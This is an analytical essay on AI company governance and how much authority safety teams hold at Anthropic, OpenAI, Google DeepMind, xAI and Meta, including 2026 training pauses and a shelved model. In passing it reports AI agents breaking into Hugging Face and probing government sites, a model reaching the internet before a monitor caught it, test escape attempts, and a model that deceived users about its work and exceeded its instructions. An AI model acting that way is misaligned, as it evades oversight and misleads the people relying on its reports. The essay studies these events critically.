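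The harder case is a dispute between the founders and the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Suppose the Trust's directors refused to release a model that Amodei wanted to launch. He could not outvote them on the board once all their seats were filled, but he could appeal to the staff, as Altman's allies did in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave, but if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's rules would let the founders and staff legally overrule the Trust.

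This safeguard is reasonable if the danger is a captured or foolish Trust, but poor if a founder has talked himself and his colleagues into a release. Anthropic's employees may be more willing than OpenAI's to side with cautious directors, since many joined because they were worried about AI risk. But they also own stock that now trades every day, and blocking a model would lower the stock's price.

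For now, Anthropic's structure protects the founders' beliefs from outsiders much more than it protects a safety team from the founders. Safety staff therefore depend on the sincerity and judgment of the seven founders more than the existence of an independent Trust would suggest. The founders may have intended this arrangement, since they described themselves in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

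The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The Trust would become dominant, and its trustees' views would matter much more than they do now.

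In late October the Trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz called the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body", which seems fair, since none of the four has spent a career on alignment. Christiano was among the first trustees in 2023 but left the next year for a government job. The current trustees could hire advisers, and a former central banker may be better than most alignment researchers at resisting pressure, but they would rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous. The board's own safety and risk committee has a similar makeup. Its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former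 White House official.

A structure that controls votes addresses only part of the problem, because OpenAI's directors were not defeated by votes. Anthropic's suppliers now own some of the company and finance some of its purchases. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the offering and could still lend another $10 billion on certain conditions; Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock, supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. Either company could make a long delay painful for Anthropic without a vote.

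Anthropic has more money than OpenAI had in 2023. Zinner put its proceeds at about $117 billion, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion already on hand. But Mowshowitz also estimated that Anthropic had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, more than three times those two sums combined. Sales of future models have to cover most of the difference, so directors who delayed a model's release by a year would also put those payments at risk.

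## When safety concerns delayed or stopped a model

A developer loses time and money when it delays a model, so delays are better evidence of its leaders' priorities than speeches or new committees. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their most advanced models in 2026, after AI agents at several companies had got around the limits on what they could access. Most famously, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the caution came from leaders' beliefs and how much from alarm or embarrassment.

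### OpenAI's summer slowdown

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required.

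OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown on August 18. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the disclosure and restarted on August 28. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

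OpenAI's own evaluations raised the concern about Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so the evaluations triggered a written rule that slowed the product, as intended. The two-week pause, however, was a response to the incident, and OpenAI's leaders could hardly have done nothing. It is unclear whether they would have applied the rule to Astra as firmly a year earlier, before their models had attacked anyone.

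OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. The Superalignment team had struggled for ten months to get chips, but OpenAI accepted this large, continuing use of computing power within weeks of the breach. The company also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, so for a while safety researchers could run experiments that other researchers had to postpone.

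The delay to the product itself lasted only weeks. Astra was on sale within five weeks of the August 7 announcement, and demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Each week of delay must still have cost the company a good deal of revenue.

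Sam Altman presented the slowdown as long-standing policy, writing that "we always said we would take action" if models' capabilities outran safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. Freedman thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and argued that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If so, Altman could have had a sound business reason to pause, whatever he believed about catastrophic AI risk.

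### The second pause

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, this time after an automated monitor flagged a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the monitor caught the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after about two and a half hours.

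That is longer than the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced a month earlier for the most severe alerts. This alert may have had a lower priority. If it didn't, the responders either broke the new rule or found it harder to follow than OpenAI expected. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever code the researchers are running. The control doesn't help people decide faster whether to give that order, but OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

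According to dates OpenAI later gave, its second pause began five days before it disclosed, on Friday, September 25, that it was reviewing incidents involving federal websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, had put the decision just hours after that disclosure, which made it look as if publicity had forced the pause. If OpenAI's dates are right, the company stopped its most valuable research before the public knew there was a new problem. This is better evidence of internal resolve than the August pause, though the monitor that raised the alarm was part of a system OpenAI had expanded because of the July breach.

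OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, turned some of this caution into procedure. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. If the safety evidence is inadequate, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at all three stages. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

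These rules improve the mandate of safety staff and give them somewhat more freedom to speak, but they are less clear about how much power the staff have. 日本時事新聞 reports that the advisory group may examine decisions, not that it must, so executives could still make an important decision without the group if they thought its review unnecessary.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised safety concerns about the model during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

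Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more deceptive and exceeded its instructions more often. It didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done, and it continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

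The first Astra had set that standard unusually high. OpenAI reported on September 1 that the model never tried to break into the surrounding systems in tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried 56% of the time. Executives had just advertised Astra as their most aligned model, so they would have found it awkward to replace it a month later with one that lied more.

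This is the strongest case for the view that safety staff had real authority. Nobody outside the company was using the model, so there had been no outside complaints. Researchers found a problem, the head of safety systems defended the result in public, and OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. It is unclear who made the final decision or whether product executives resisted, but the outcome is what one would expect if the safety team's advice counted.

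There are also commercial explanations. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so the model was a faulty product as well as a safety risk. OpenAI already had the first Astra on sale, so waiting cost it less. It was also preparing to sell shares while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and another incident that autumn could have cost it far more than a missed launch. A safety team would have found it harder to stop a model that behaved perfectly for paying customers but could help someone build a weapon.

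Zeff wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release, while Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called it a delay. Both were right in a sense, because GPT-6.1 never came out but OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers got a better model about a month later than OpenAI had planned.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI had been much less patient under the same chief executive. Its Preparedness team had about a week to test GPT-4o before the model's launch in May 2024, according to a Washington Post report that July. Staff told the newspaper they felt pressure to hurry and said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

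In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to test OpenAI's new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is plausible for tests that software can run and score, but less plausible for the slower search for dangers nobody has thought of yet, where a tester with only a few days has little chance to investigate an odd result.

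OpenAI did delay one model for safety in this period. In the summer of 2025, Altman postponed a model with publicly downloadable *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV. The company released the model that August. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it earned nothing directly from free downloads. But the decision shows that Altman would sometimes wait without an incident prompting him, at least when he couldn't correct a mistake later.

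### The petition and the evaluators

In the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, AI company employees, including 394 at OpenAI, asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did three of Anthropic's co-founders, including Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within hours.

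Some people in the industry credited the petition with the training pauses. Nolan quotes a post by Roon, an online commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the petition and suggested pausing proactively next time. It is hard to tell whether the petition caused the pauses, because the same incidents led employees to sign it and companies to stop training. A chief executive who endorses a petition within hours probably doesn't need much persuading, though endorsing it is also an easy way to avoid an argument with hundreds of employees.

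The government has not built the mechanism requested in the petition. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in late September might make a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't start one. In a September policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

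In late autumn, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more specific proposal. They suggested limits on how far AI systems could exceed human abilities, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that they left open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the check. They also described the company's own pause as a competitive disadvantage. The proposal would be more useful to safety staff if it included numbers, because they could then show an executive that a model had reached a limit.

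OpenAI has done better on Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In early October, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed could still only "hope that OpenAI will follow through". By November, assessors from four outside organizations were working inside the company. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it has kept the promise in part. The access may not last, and outsiders will learn more when an assessor wants to publish something the company dislikes.

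### Anthropic's promises and pauses

The earliest expensive delay was the release of Anthropic's first Claude model. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023. The company later said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic may have given up the lead in the chatbot market by waiting, and no incident or public campaign forced it to wait.

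Anthropic's decision to hold back a model is good evidence that its founders believed in the risk, but weak evidence about the power of a safety team. The founders raised the concern and made the decision themselves, so nobody had to overrule them. Anthropic was also a young research company with no product to protect, and it had promised its suppliers far less money than it has since. The AI race began anyway after ChatGPT's success, which made the restraint look futile.

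In September 2023 Anthropic tried to turn such restraint into a rule. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company sorted models by level of danger and promised to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. A safety researcher could point to this promise in an argument with an executive. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the promise was a step toward formal authority, although Anthropic's board could change the policy.

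Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic added that dangerous abilities had proved harder to measure than it had hoped, and that governments had done little to impose rules on all AI companies. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular public reports on risk and provides for a delay if Anthropic is leading the field and its executives think the risk of catastrophe is significant.

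The reasons are respectable, but they rest on the argument about a more dangerous rival, which can be used to overrule any safety team. The change also weakened the position of safety staff. They previously had to show that a model was dangerous and the safeguards inadequate, and now they may also have to show that Anthropic is ahead, which is outside their expertise. The executives who removed the promise had warned about catastrophe for years, but their belief did not protect the strongest rule their safety staff had.

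Six months later, Anthropic paused some training anyway. On August 14, it published a 186-page report arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic may have meant that a pause would be unnecessary once its safeguards were finished, and that it had stopped some work to finish them.

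Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a person. Moving the engineers was probably the most expensive of these measures, because they would otherwise have been building products to sell. The move began before the summer's incidents.

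Anthropic made most of these changes before September 12, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. The clearest change since then is that the company began working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised. No Anthropic model is publicly known to have been delayed since the essay, and the company released a new top model in November, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Amodei had left any lasting slowdown to joint agreements, so the essay gave his own safety staff little immediate help in delaying anything.

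### Belief or pressure

| Decision | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Known cost | Outside event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude held back, 2022 | Anthropic's founders | Anthropic's founders | Possibly the lead in chatbots | None |
| OpenAI's downloadable model postponed, 2025 | Unclear | Altman announced it | Several weeks | None known |
| Astra slowed and training paused, summer 2026 | OpenAI's evaluators and incident responders | OpenAI's leaders | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Hugging Face incident |
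| Training paused at Anthropic, summer 2026 | Incident reports | Anthropic's leaders | Several weeks of some training | Two incidents |
| Training and evaluation paused at OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated monitor | Unclear | Eleven days | A model reached the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Researchers testing the model | Unclear | The October launch | No new one, but strong public pressure |

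Altman's stated fear of catastrophe can't by itself explain why OpenAI hurried its tests in 2024 but shelved a model in 2026, because he had held that fear since at least 2015. Between those two decisions, the models became more dangerous and caused visible harm. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the developers. Four of the six decisions in the table came within about three months of that incident.

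Outside pressure can also slow a release without a safety team's help. In June 2026, before the incident, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

But pressure doesn't fully explain OpenAI's response either. A company that wanted only to calm the public could have hired a security firm, apologized and carried on training. OpenAI instead stopped its most advanced work twice, the second time apparently before it told anyone, and then withheld a model that outsiders had never used. Leaders who had worried for a decade about losing control of AI were probably quicker to treat the incident as a warning rather than an ordinary software fault. Upper echelons theory predicts that executives' existing beliefs will affect how they interpret bad news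 in this way.

Most likely, the incidents gave safety staff the chance to intervene, and leaders' belief in catastrophic risk affected how much they let them do. Employees also had influence, since a chief executive who ignored a petition from 394 of them would have risked many resignations. If so, safety staff gained real authority in the second half of 2026, but much of it depended on recent alarm. It could fade if a year passed without another serious incident, except where the company had built it into rules or equipment, such as the 35-second halt.

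The pauses were also short compared with the extra year or two of study that Amodei hopes for. OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and it used them mainly to repair its containment and monitoring. Those repairs were worthwhile, but they delay a model far less than waiting for researchers to learn how to make the models trustworthy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in the same few days that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the advice of others, so the staff who gained power over a release had less reason to feel secure in their jobs.

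## Comparing developers whose leaders differ

In July 2026 a panel of outside experts gave its top three safety scores to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders fear an AI catastrophe. But it gave Meta about twice xAI's score, even though Elon Musk had been warning about AI for nearly a decade before he founded xAI and Meta's leaders had spent much of that time dismissing such warnings. If leaders' belief in catastrophic risk protects safety teams, xAI's safety staff should be among the best protected in the industry and Meta's among the worst.

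### What the AI Safety Index measures

These scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, six of them academics, graded the companies in the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as zero. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which used a very similar method.

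| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 | Existential safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | F | F |

Small differences in these scores mean very little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary. xAI's drop was much larger, but xAI also didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, so the reviewers had less information.

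Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with a different finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous. All four backed away from the promise that would have hurt their business most, although leaders at three of them feared catastrophe and leaders at the fourth mostly didn't.

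The index covers much more than the standing of safety staff, including watermarks, privacy, military contracts and how models perform on standard tests. Only four of the 37 indicators fall under governance, and three of those are about whistleblowing. None measures the number of safety researchers, their share of computing power, or how often executives follow their advice.

The institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that scored below Meta, was the only company to give a figure, "10+".

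Using the index to test whether belief matters is also partly circular. One indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and another records whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it. A company could therefore score slightly higher because of its leaders' speeches, even if it treated its safety staff exactly as a rival did. This makes xAI's failing grade more striking. The institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

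### Anthropic's founders as its safety leaders

Seven people who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 founded Anthropic. According to inter.capital, an investment firm's site, they cited differences over OpenAI's direction on safety. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. In Hirschman's terms, this was an unusually large exit. OpenAI lost several of the people best placed to argue for caution, and they then built its strongest competitor.

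Because of this history, safety staff at Anthropic rarely have to persuade their bosses that catastrophic risk is real. Some of the bosses do safety work themselves. Chris Olah, a co-founder, leads research on *interpretability*, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. In October 2024 the company made another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees whether it follows its own safety policy.

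None of the other four developers has put its safety work so close to the top of the company. But Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he checked the safeguards while helping to lead the research that made the models more capable. Banks don't normally let the head of trading also serve as chief risk officer, however prudent that person is.

The arrangement also makes it harder for a junior researcher to complain about a safety decision, since the complaint may be about a founder. The Future of Life Institute rated the five companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, and Anthropic's had the highest average, 5.7 out of 10. But Anthropic scored zero on the criterion for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, while OpenAI and Google each scored 10. The institute also gives a zero when it finds no information, so Anthropic may have such a channel without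 describing it.

Staff have also had trouble relying on the company's rules to stay the same. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 20 months to May 2025 and five between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The first of those five removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic calls the policy a "living document", and many of the revisions may be sensible corrections.

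Anthropic also describes the danger differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk in its share-offering document, and he thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He described its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic told investors it must achieve to keep up with rivals. In September, Amodei gave this same process as his first reason for slowing down.

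Outsiders don't know what share of Anthropic's staff or computing power goes to safety. In its survey response, Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability, testing for dangerous abilities, and safeguards against misuse. It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic spends proportionally more on these teams than OpenAI does, but nobody outside the two companies can check.

### Google DeepMind and its parent's money

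At Google DeepMind, the leaders who fear a catastrophe don't control the money. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg run the laboratory or its research, but Google pays for it, and Google's executives answer to shareholders who invested mostly in an advertising business.

Google's ownership of DeepMind has some advantages for safety staff. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind doesn't have to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors who want fast growth in AI revenue, and Google could more easily afford a delayed model. The disadvantage is that Google builds Gemini into its search engine, phones and office software. A safety team that wants another month is asking to delay products run by powerful executives elsewhere in Google, and Hassabis would have to win the argument for the delay.

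Google's refusal to give DeepMind legal independence in 2021 did not stop the safety staff from growing. In August 2024, DeepMind's main team working on existential risk wrote on the Alignment Forum, a research site, that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far that year. Legg was its executive sponsor. This is the best data on the growth of any safety team at the five companies, but it omits the team's size. DeepMind may also have been hiring other researchers just as quickly, in which case the team's share of the staff would not have risen.

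The team's power over releases is harder to establish. In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind was the only one of the five companies to report that it had fully implemented its safety framework. Yet the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at the company could halt a release without the executives' agreement. These findings are compatible, because a company can fully implement a framework that doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

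Google DeepMind also told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations, and that the summary published with the model did not mention them. The changes probably were minor, but safety staff can only vouch for the version they tested, so they need to be able to decide whether a late change is minor enough to skip new tests.

There is no well-documented case of Google overruling DeepMind's safety staff on a release. Perhaps Google defers to them, or perhaps DeepMind's leaders have learned not to ask for delays they won't get. A real test would be a model that Hassabis wanted to hold and Google's product executives wanted to launch. Hassabis has said he would support a pause in frontier development, but, like Altman and Amodei, only if others stop too, so his statement doesn't show whether Google would accept a delay by DeepMind alone.

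### xAI, the hardest case

xAI did have safety staff. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, led both research and safety, according to Fortune (2026), so the staff had a senior leader. Norman Mu, who headed a safety team there, wrote in a farewell post in February 2026 that it had produced the company's first risk management framework and its first model cards, which describe how a model performed in tests.

Most of what is known about the team's decline comes from that month. Ba announced his departure on February 10. The next day Musk told staff that xAI would have four main areas, none of them safety: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and Macrohard, a project to run a software company with AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

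Former employees then described the company to The Verge. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). Ha's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (2026) reports that a former employee thought Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged". Musk replied that safety is everyone's job (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026).

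Musk's reply resembles OpenAI's argument for integration. Engineers who build a model should care about its safety, but somebody still has to spend weeks testing whether it can help make a weapon, and an engineer with a product deadline is unlikely to volunteer. OpenAI's integration moved safety staff under a research executive, whereas, if the former employees are right, xAI had hardly any safety staff left.

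The criticism came from only two anonymous former employees, and much of it concerned sexual content, which is a matter for an ethics team. However, the Future of Life Institute's later review is consistent with their criticism. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting the danger thresholds in the company's framework to release decisions. In the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI had answered "No" when asked if it had a plan to keep AGI controllable, safe and beneficial.

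xAI's problems may have started before the departures. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer. Kim claims that he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. These are allegations in a lawsuit, not established facts.

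xAI had also given up a legal commitment. It registered as a benefit corporation in 2023, with a stated purpose of helping society and the environment, but ended that status in May 2024. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought the company in February 2026.

Musk seems to have a different theory of what makes AI safe. That explains all this better than the idea that he never believed his own warnings, which he was making long before he had an AI company to promote. When he launched xAI in 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. On this theory, training a model to refuse requests or avoid subjects is at best a distraction and might teach it to lie. Someone who holds this theory can be terrified of AI and still see little use for most of what a safety team does.

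Musk also has an unusually strong motive to race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut back more on safety the worse they think a rival's victory would be. Musk spent years suing OpenAI, which he thinks betrayed its founding purpose. If he thinks an OpenAI victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, he could fear catastrophe as much as anyone and still choose speed over safety.

Either way, xAI is strong evidence that a leader's fear of catastrophe isn't enough to protect a safety team. The leader also has to believe that the team's work reduces the danger, and care more about reducing it than about releasing sooner.

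### Meta's safety team under doubtful leaders

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said in 2017 that people who promote doomsday scenarios about AI were being "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for years that fears of extinction were badly mistaken. Even so, Meta published its first framework for catastrophic risks in February 2025, while LeCun was still there.

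Meta now has a team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and alignment in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its most advanced models. It also has an AI security team. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced the model's catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the successor reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta added several layers of protection, tested them, and released the model.

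These reports are fairly good evidence that a company can have a working safety team even if its founder doesn't fear extinction from AI. Staff at Meta tested the models, recorded an unwelcome result and got engineers to respond to it. But Meta released the models in both cases, so the reports don't show whether the team could have stopped a release.

There are some reasons to doubt it. The team belongs to the division whose models it assesses. The institute's reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. Fortune (2026) also described a second, product-focused AI unit working alongside the Superintelligence Labs, and it is unclear how much say the safety team has in that unit.

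The timing of the first report is a weaker reason. Meta unveiled Muse Spark on April 8, but the report is dated April 28, so outsiders had no full account to check for almost three weeks. The safety work may have been on time, because Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model extensively before deployment.

The team's name may be a sign of the copying that Meyer and Rowan described, since OpenAI's Preparedness team was already years old. But even a copied team can become useful if it hires competent people and they find something alarming.

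Meta has a poor record on employee speech. It obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. She did not work on AI safety, but a safety researcher thinking of going public would have noticed the ruling.

The views of Meta's leaders have also changed, so the company is a less useful contrast than it was in 2023. In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about them. LeCun left in late 2025. Reviewers for the 2026 index welcomed signs that Meta had begun to engage with risks from frontier models, but still gave it an F for existential safety. None of this amounts to a warning of human extinction, but Meta's leaders now seem to regard severe AI risk as one of the risks a large company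 has to manage.

### The five companies side by side

| Part of standing | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Responsible Scaling Policy, ninth version | Preparedness Framework, revised April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | A framework whose thresholds don't bind releases | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Anthropic, July 2026; Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
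| Reporting line | Co-founders lead some of the work | Through a research executive since July 2026 | A co-founder sponsored the main team in 2024 | A co-founder until February 2026; not disclosed since | Inside the division that builds the models | Fortune, February 2026; Meta, April 2026 |
| Resources | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No evidence of a meaningful team | Not disclosed | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
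| Power over releases | Executives judge whether the conditions for a delay apply | Executives can overrule the advisory group; a board committee can block a release | Unclear who can halt a release | No defined authority | No board power over releases | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| Job security | No retaliation cases reported by June 2026 | Five dismissals, April 2024 to October 2026 | Not disclosed | One lawsuit alleges a dismissal for raising concerns | Not disclosed | Future of Life Institute, July 2026; Bloomberg, June 2026 |
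| Freedom to speak | Public reporting policy; tolerated open criticism in September 2026 | Public reporting policy; dispute over contact with an evaluator in October 2026 | Full policy not public | Policy not public | Full policy not public; enforces a non-disparagement agreement | Future of Life Institute, July 2026; Stanciuc, September 2026 |

Anthropic looks best on seniority and speech, and xAI looks worst on nearly everything. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind fall in between and are harder to rank. OpenAI has the clearest formal check on releases, a board committee that can refuse them, but it also has the most known dismissals. The dismissal count may partly reflect how closely journalists watch OpenAI, since a dismissal at Meta or Google DeepMind could easily go unreported.

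The resources row is the most frustrating because money and computing power are the easiest parts of standing to measure, and they were at the center of the complaints from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Each company could publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety without revealing anything about its models, although a rival that knew the company's total computing power might learn something from the share.

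### Why five companies can't isolate belief

Suppose a leader's belief had no effect and the five companies were ranked in random order. Meta, the only one without a prominent founder on record as fearing extinction, would still land in the bottom two 40% of the time and come last 20% of the time. So no ranking of these five, even one with Meta last, could have been strong evidence that belief matters.

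The companies also differ in many other ways, including their ability to attract scarce researchers. People who worry about AI risk tend to join the developer they think is most careful, which makes that developer's safety teams stronger and a rival's weaker. If two companies each have 50 safety researchers and ten move from one to the other, the difference between them becomes 20. Jan Leike and John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who made the same move before quitting the industry, had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, according to The Times of Israel.

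A leader's belief in catastrophic risk might explain why safety researchers gather at some companies, since Amodei's warnings help attract them. But a company with a good reputation would also attract them, even if its founder were indifferent to the risk. Once hired, the researchers can also protect their own position by threatening to leave, whatever the founder believes.

Commercial demand could also explain the ranking. Alignment research helps make a model follow instructions and report its work accurately, which business customers will pay for. A developer that sells mainly to large companies therefore has a reason to fund this research whatever its leaders believe about extinction. xAI marketed Grok partly as a chatbot that would say what others wouldn't, so the same research could make its product less distinctive. Commercial demand fits both ends of the ranking about as well as leaders'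 beliefs do. It shouldn't explain spending on work that customers never notice, such as testing whether a model would resist being shut down, so that spending would be a better indicator of belief.

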